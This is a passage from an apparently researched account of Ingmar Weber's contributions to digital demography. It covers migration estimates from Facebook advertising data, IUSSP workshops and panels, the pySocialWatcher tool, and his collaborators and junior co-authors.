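The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions about bias. Suppose the survey finds 80,000 migrants from some country and Facebook finds 60,000. If the survey misses 20 per cent of them and Facebook misses 40 per cent, the true number is 100,000. If the survey misses nobody and Facebook misses 25 per cent, it is 80,000. Both sets of assumptions fit the counts perfectly, so the researchers have to choose between them using other information, such as how the survey finds people.

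The model's estimate of the number of European migrants in 2019 was 20 per cent higher than the official figure, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (2021). The official figure could plausibly be too low, because the Office for National Statistics had found that it undercounted net migration from eight eastern European countries by 16 per cent in 2016. But Rampazzo and colleagues acknowledged that they had no ground truth to test their estimate against.

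The 2021 census later provided a check. Rampazzo, Bijak and colleagues (2026), in *Migrant age profiles reconciling digital trace and survey data*, extended the model to estimate the age and sex of the ten largest European groups in 2018 and 2019. Their estimates were closer to the census for England and Wales than those of a model based on an earlier approach. The Facebook data helped mainly with younger migrants, and the survey data with the broader age structure. This is the best check so far on the British work, although it tests the breakdown of migrants by age and sex rather than their total number. Brexit and the pandemic may also have changed who stayed between the estimates and the census.

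### Refugees from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine was a test of the claim that online data are most useful in a crisis. In *The potential of Facebook advertising data for understanding flows of people*, Minora, Bosco and colleagues (2022) counted Facebook users in each EU country who had Ukrainian as a language. Most of the team worked at the Joint Research Centre, and neither Weber nor Zagheni was a co-author. Before the invasion, the counts correlated strongly with official numbers of Ukrainians (r = 0.93 after correcting for how many people in each country used Facebook).

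To estimate arrivals, the researchers assumed that the number of Ukrainians in a country rose by the same percentage as the number of Ukrainian-speaking users. By their estimate, Poland accounted for 33 per cent of the EU's increase five weeks into the war, Germany for 17 per cent and Czechia for 15 per cent.

The strong correlation is only weak evidence about the arrivals, because it describes migrants who had settled before the war. Facebook also counts everyone active in the past 30 days, so a woman who crossed Poland on her way to Germany could appear in both countries. Minora and colleagues found a similar trend in UN data on arrivals in Poland and Hungary, but those data record border crossings, which also include people in transit. The agreement suggests that the Facebook data picked up the movement quickly, but it does not show where people settled.

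### How accurately Facebook labels its users

Grow and colleagues (2022) checked some of Facebook's labels against what users reported. Rampazzo and colleagues report that sex matched in 98 to 99 per cent of cases and that age was similarly reliable across the main age groups. Minora and colleagues report that the region where someone lived was the most likely to be wrong, because Facebook partly infers it and people move.

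This is reassuring about age and sex, which users enter themselves, but less so about migration, since Facebook has to infer who is a migrant. Spyratos and colleagues had tested this in a small survey, mostly of people they knew. Of 62 respondents who lived abroad, 35 found that Facebook labelled them as expats of their home country. Fourteen of those 35 said they had never given Facebook their home town, so the company must have used other information as well. The sample was too small and unusual to give an error rate, and some respondents had looked at the wrong page.

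A larger check is under way at the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Rostock. From January to March 2025, researchers surveyed users in Britain and Germany whom Facebook's parent company, Meta, classified as having previously lived in Poland. According to the institute's *Combining Digital Trace Data and Representative Surveys to Estimate and Predict Migration*, they are comparing the answers with Meta's estimates and with the UN definition of a migrant. They are also looking for people with several accounts and users whose software disguises their location.

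Facebook told the US financial regulator that about 11 per cent of its monthly active accounts in 2018 and 2019 were duplicates and another 5 per cent were false, mostly in Southeast Asia. These accounts may be part of the reason for the surplus of Filipinos that Spyratos and colleagues found in Spain and Italy but could not explain.

Facebook can also change the labels without notice. In December 2018, between the two summers of the British study, it replaced "expat from country x" with a phrase about people who used to live there. Rampazzo and colleagues could not tell whether the company had also changed the algorithm. If it had, the new algorithm would have caused some of the apparent change in migration between 2018 and 2019.

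### Access to the data today

The Yahoo studies used records held by Weber's employer, so outsiders could not easily repeat them. The 2014 study was possible because researchers could collect tweets cheaply, which they could no longer do after Twitter, now called X, ended free access to its programming interface in 2023.

Meta still reported audiences by previous country of residence in early 2025, when the Rostock researchers ran their survey. But in 2026 Rampazzo and colleagues listed licensing restrictions, changes to the platform and changes to its migrant labels among the weaknesses of these data. Some recent work has gone back to partnerships. In 2025 Chi and colleagues worked with Meta to estimate monthly migration flows across 181 countries from privacy-protected Facebook records. Such records can show people moving, which audience estimates cannot do directly.

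## Workshops, panels, tools and students

Weber and Zagheni also tried to draw other researchers into the field, mostly through a panel that the IUSSP set up in 2015. The IUSSP lists 13 workshops, tutorials and symposia that the panel held between March 2016 and October 2018. Announcements and reports name Weber as an organiser of three, all in 2017.

### The 2017 tutorials and the Montreal workshop

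On 4 April 2017 Weber and Bogdan State taught a half-day tutorial on digital demography at the World Wide Web conference in Perth, Australia. They believed it was the first of its kind. Weber had been teaching tutorials at computer science conferences and summer schools since 2012, on topics such as politics and Twitter.

The Perth tutorial was for people who could already process data but knew little demography. Its first half covered the standard methods, including the life table, which shows how many people survive to each age, and survival analysis, which studies the time until an event such as death. Survival analysis has to include people who are still alive when a study ends, even though their dates of death are unknown, because leaving them out would make lives look too short. Weber and State suggested that internet companies could use demographers' methods to study when users abandon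 a service.

Their tutorial paper also describes a problem that can mislead newcomers. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so an ordinary regression cannot separate the effects of being 30, living in 2017 and having been born in 1987.

The second half covered online sources. The paper's examples include using online obituaries to improve estimates of cancer deaths and using web searches to study abortion. Weber and State also taught participants how to collect open data from the web and how to deal with bias.

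They covered similar material on 10 July at a computational social science conference in Cologne. IUSSP's *Tutorial on Digital Demography* lists both men as leaders and contacts.

At the Montreal workshop on 15 May, participants presented their own research. Weber ran it with Zagheni and Tom Le Grand of the University of Montreal, the day before a conference on web and social media. In the call for papers, IUSSP's *Social Media and Demographic Research*, the organisers asked for work on topics such as estimating current migration from online data and drawing conclusions from unrepresentative samples. According to IUSSP's *Recent research and training workshops on social media data*, the workshop brought together demographers from Montreal and elsewhere and computer scientists who regularly attended the conference. The same report gives a figure of 45 participants for a training session Zagheni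 led in Chicago but none for Perth or Montreal, so the size of Weber's audiences is unknown.

The Montreal organisers also promised to invite the best contributors to submit their papers to a special issue of *Demographic Research*. It is unclear whether this issue appeared. The organisers of a Munich workshop made the same offer in MPIDR's *Demographic Research with Web and Social Media Data* (2019), so the issue was apparently still open two years later. According to *Demographic Research*'s *About Special Collections*, the journal publishes each accepted paper immediately and groups the papers only after the last one has come out. Some of the Montreal papers could therefore have appeared as ordinary articles even if nobody completed the collection.

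### Who reached which audience

In April 2017, Weber and Zagheni roughly divided the teaching between them, with Weber teaching demography to computer scientists and Zagheni teaching computing to demographers. Three weeks after the Perth tutorial, Zagheni and two colleagues from the University of Washington, Lee Fiorio and Kivan Polimis, led the Chicago session at the annual meeting of the Population Association of America. They showed demographers how to collect data from Twitter and Facebook through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer program request data from another. The IUSSP panel held another training workshop that October at an international population conference in Cape Town, but its list of events does not include the trainers' names.

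Over a longer period the pattern is less even.

| Event | Setting | Organisers | Weber's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellevue, November 2016 | Computing conference | Feehan, Zagheni | None |
| Perth, April 2017 | Computing conference | Weber, State | Leader |
| Chicago, April 2017 | Demographers' conference | Zagheni, Fiorio, Polimis | None |
| Montreal, May 2017 | Computing conference | Zagheni, Weber, Le Grand | Leader |
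| Cologne, July 2017 | Computational social science conference | State, Weber | Leader |
| Denver, April 2018 | Demographers' conference | Zagheni, Billari, Abel | None |
| Stanford, June 2018 | Computing conference | Committee including Zagheni and State | Keynote speaker |
| Rostock, October 2018 | Separate symposium | MPIDR | Speaker |
| Munich, June 2019 | Computing conference | Alburez-Gutierrez, Gil Clavel, Zagheni | None |
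| Doha, November 2019 | Computing conference | Del Fava, Zagheni | None |

Zagheni worked with both audiences. He helped run every workshop in the table that was held at a computing conference, except the tutorial by Weber and State. Two months before Perth, he also spoke to computer science students at the University of Washington. In his slides for that talk, *Data Science, Demography and Social Media* (Zagheni, 2017), he promised to explain how demographic thinking helps researchers make sense of biased data and how misuse of the new tools could be dangerous.

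The events that Weber organised were all at conferences on computing or computational social science, but he also spoke to demographers. MPIDR's *Symposium on Digital Demography* (2018) lists him among 16 speakers at the Rostock meeting that marked the launch of Zagheni's laboratory. At Stanford he gave one of two keynotes, on using online advertising systems as a source of global demographic data, according to MPIDR's *Making Sense of Online Data for Population Research* (2018). The record therefore supports only half of the supposed division of labour, since Weber concentrated on computer scientists but Zagheni also engaged with them.

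The workshops were also small. IUSSP's *Web, Social Media, and Cellphone Data for Demographic Research* reports about 25 attendees in Bellevue, and IUSSP's *Computational Methods and Data Sources for Migration Research in the Digital Era* reports 21 in Doha. At that size, the workshops could help form a network of specialists but could not have trained many demographers.

At an earlier workshop, in Cologne in May 2016, specialists discussed one team's use of Instagram profiles to infer the age, race and sex of people in and around Manhattan. The team's model was fairly good at recognising sex but less accurate about race, and it was overconfident. IUSSP's *Exploring the Applications and Implications of Social Media and Demographic Research* records that participants in the closing discussion asked for a primer to help computer scientists and demographers talk to each other. State had co-hosted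 the workshop, and the Perth tutorial eleven months later met much the same need, but nothing in the record shows that the request led to it.

### The 2019 conference in Doha

The Doha workshop preceded the eleventh International Conference on Social Informatics, also held in Doha, where Weber then worked. Weber is listed first among the seven editors of the conference proceedings, *Social Informatics* (Weber, Darwish and colleagues, 2019). The other editors included Kareem Darwish, from Weber's own institute, and Zagheni and Samin Aref, from MPIDR.

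Demography was prominent at SocInfo 2019. The organisers listed "Digital and Computational Demography" as a topic in their call for papers. The Italian demographer Francesco Billari gave the opening keynote, on the digital revolution, family and reproduction, and Zagheni chaired a panel of five migration researchers. Ridhi Kashyap helped to select the workshops, and State the tutorials. The published programme does not list Weber as a speaker or session chair. His editorship is good evidence that he helped to bring demographic research into a computing publication, but it does not show who invited the demographers.

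### Three IUSSP panels

The IUSSP has had three successive panels on the subject.

| Panel | Years | Chairs | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Data and Population Processes | 2015–2018 | Probably Zagheni and Billari | Connect demographers with data scientists and train young researchers |
| Digital Demography | 2019–2022 | Zagheni and Billari | Consolidate the field and study how digital life affects health and demographic behaviour |
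| Digital and Computational Demography | 2022–2026 | Kashyap | Study digital change and sustainable development, and apply methods such as simulation and machine learning |

IUSSP's *Scientific Panel on Digital and Computational Demography* names Weber as a member of the third panel. He almost certainly belonged to the first two as well, because IUSSP lists their members by institution and both lists include Saarland University. Weber joined Saarland only in September 2022, but IUSSP seems to use people's current employers. It likewise lists the first panel's chairs only as Bocconi University and MPIDR, the institutions of Billari and Zagheni.

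The first panel focused on the workshops described above. The second began in the same way, with meetings in Seville, Munich, New York and Doha in 2019, but had to cancel a workshop on text analysis in Washington in April 2020. That July it held an online seminar on digital methods for studying COVID-19. In December 2021 Zagheni chaired the panel's round table on the field's highlights and future. The conference programme does not list Weber among the four speakers.

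Under Kashyap, the third panel has done more in the global South. It held a training workshop on migration and digital trace data in Lilongwe, Malawi, in May 2024, and a symposium on measuring Latin American migration in Montevideo in February 2025. It has also taught demographers to simulate families and populations. Zagheni, the colleague who introduced Weber to demography, is not listed as a member, so Weber has stayed on the panels longer than Zagheni. However, membership is weak evidence of work done, and IUSSP's list of the third panel's activities does not show which members ran them.

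The third panel had no successor by June 2026, when IUSSP's *Current Panels* still listed it with 2026 as its final year. Several other panels had started in 2026, on subjects such as adult mortality and low fertility, but none was on digital data.

MPIDR also continues to offer training. In November 2025 it ran a free five-day course, open to doctoral students and researchers elsewhere. MPIDR's *Topics in Digital and Computational Demography* lists nine instructors, including Zagheni, who taught the first day with Tom Theile. The topics included correcting bias in digital trace data, the ethics of using it, and Bayesian statistics. Weber was not an instructor, which is unsurprising because he has no post at the institute, but the course shows that MPIDR can now teach the subject without him.

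### A tool for collecting audience estimates

Anyone can get an audience estimate by filling in a form on Facebook's advertising page, but a study of migrants by age, sex and origin needs thousands of estimates, too many to collect by hand. pySocialWatcher, a free Python program, collects them automatically. According to the World Bank's *Getting Started with Facebook Marketing API*, Matheus Araujo began writing it at the Qatar Computing Research Institute under Weber's supervision.

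The user lists the traits of interest in a file, and the program asks Facebook for an estimate for every combination. An example in the documentation concerns interest in football in six Gulf states. It covers two sexes, two age ranges, one level of education, two language settings (Arabic speakers and everyone), expats and non-expats, and two categories of interest:

6 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 requests

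The program regularly saves its progress, so a user whose collection breaks off can resume it.

Araujo put the code for *pySocialWatcher* online in January 2017. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of free software, lists 52 forks, which are copies that other programmers made to change or extend the code. This is only a rough guide to its use, since some people may never run their copy and others may run the program without making a fork. The original code was last changed in December 2022, and Araujo has asked users for help because he has very little time to maintain it.

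João Palotti adapted pySocialWatcher for a newer release of Python, and the World Bank recommended his version in its tutorial. Palotti, Adler and colleagues (2020), including Weber, used pySocialWatcher in *Monitoring of the Venezuelan exodus through Facebook's advertising platform* to follow Venezuelans in 17 countries from May 2018 to February 2019. realgoodresearch's *mySocialWatcher*, built by another group, runs many copies of the program at once and stores the results in a single database.

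The clearest case of demographers using pySocialWatcher without Weber is *Combining social media and survey data to nowcast migrant stocks* (Alexander, Polimis and Zagheni, 2020). Nowcasting means estimating the present from data that arrive sooner than the official figures. The researchers started using the tool to collect estimates for American states in January 2017, the month Araujo published it, and repeated the collection every two or three months. They used six rounds of data, the last from March 2018.

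The researchers' model first corrects the Facebook data with a regression. It follows the approach of the 2017 study by Zagheni, Weber and Gummadi, but uses migrants' share of each age group instead of counts and lets the correction vary by state. The researchers estimated the correction from the first round of Facebook data and the 2016 survey, then applied it to the later rounds. Both the tool and the method therefore trace back to work in which Weber took part.

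The model also projects the survey's own trend forward and combines that projection with the corrected Facebook data, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If, for example, the corrected Facebook data put Mexicans at 6.6 per cent of an age group and the survey's past trend pointed to 6.2 per cent, the final estimate would fall between the two.

Alexander and colleagues tested the model on migrants from Mexico, India and Germany, and it outperformed models that used only Facebook data or only the survey. But because they estimated the correction once, a later change in who uses Facebook could look like migration.

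Weber was not in the group that used it, but the group included Zagheni, his closest collaborator in demography, and Polimis, who had taught the Chicago session on collecting Facebook data.

### Students and junior co-authors

Araujo is the only junior researcher in this work whom a document clearly identifies as supervised by Weber. The World Bank says this supervision took place at a research institute but does not mention a thesis. Araujo was first author of a 2017 paper with Weber, Yelena Mejova and Fabrício Benevenuto on using Facebook audiences to monitor diseases linked to lifestyle. He asks users of the program to cite that paper.

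Several other people wrote with Weber early in their careers, but co-authorship does not make them his students. Bogdan State took his doctorate at Stanford and was already working at Facebook when he and Weber taught the Perth tutorial, so he is better described as a collaborator. Weber's work did influence State, who says the e-mail paper led to their joint study.

Francesco Rampazzo presented the model of migrants in Britain at the Doha workshop in November 2019, while he was a doctoral student at the University of Southampton. He had already been first author of a 2018 paper on using Facebook's advertising data to study men's fertility. Karri Haranko was first author of another 2018 paper, on professional gender gaps across American cities. MPIDR has since listed Haranko as an outside partner at Aalto University in Finland.

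Weber and Zagheni both co-wrote the two 2018 papers, and the author lists do not show which of them, if either, guided the first author. Co-authorship also does not show whether Weber guided Masoomali Fatehkia, who worked with him and Kashyap on the gap between women's and men's internet access. The joint papers show that Weber worked with younger researchers on demographic questions, but they do not establish that he trained them.
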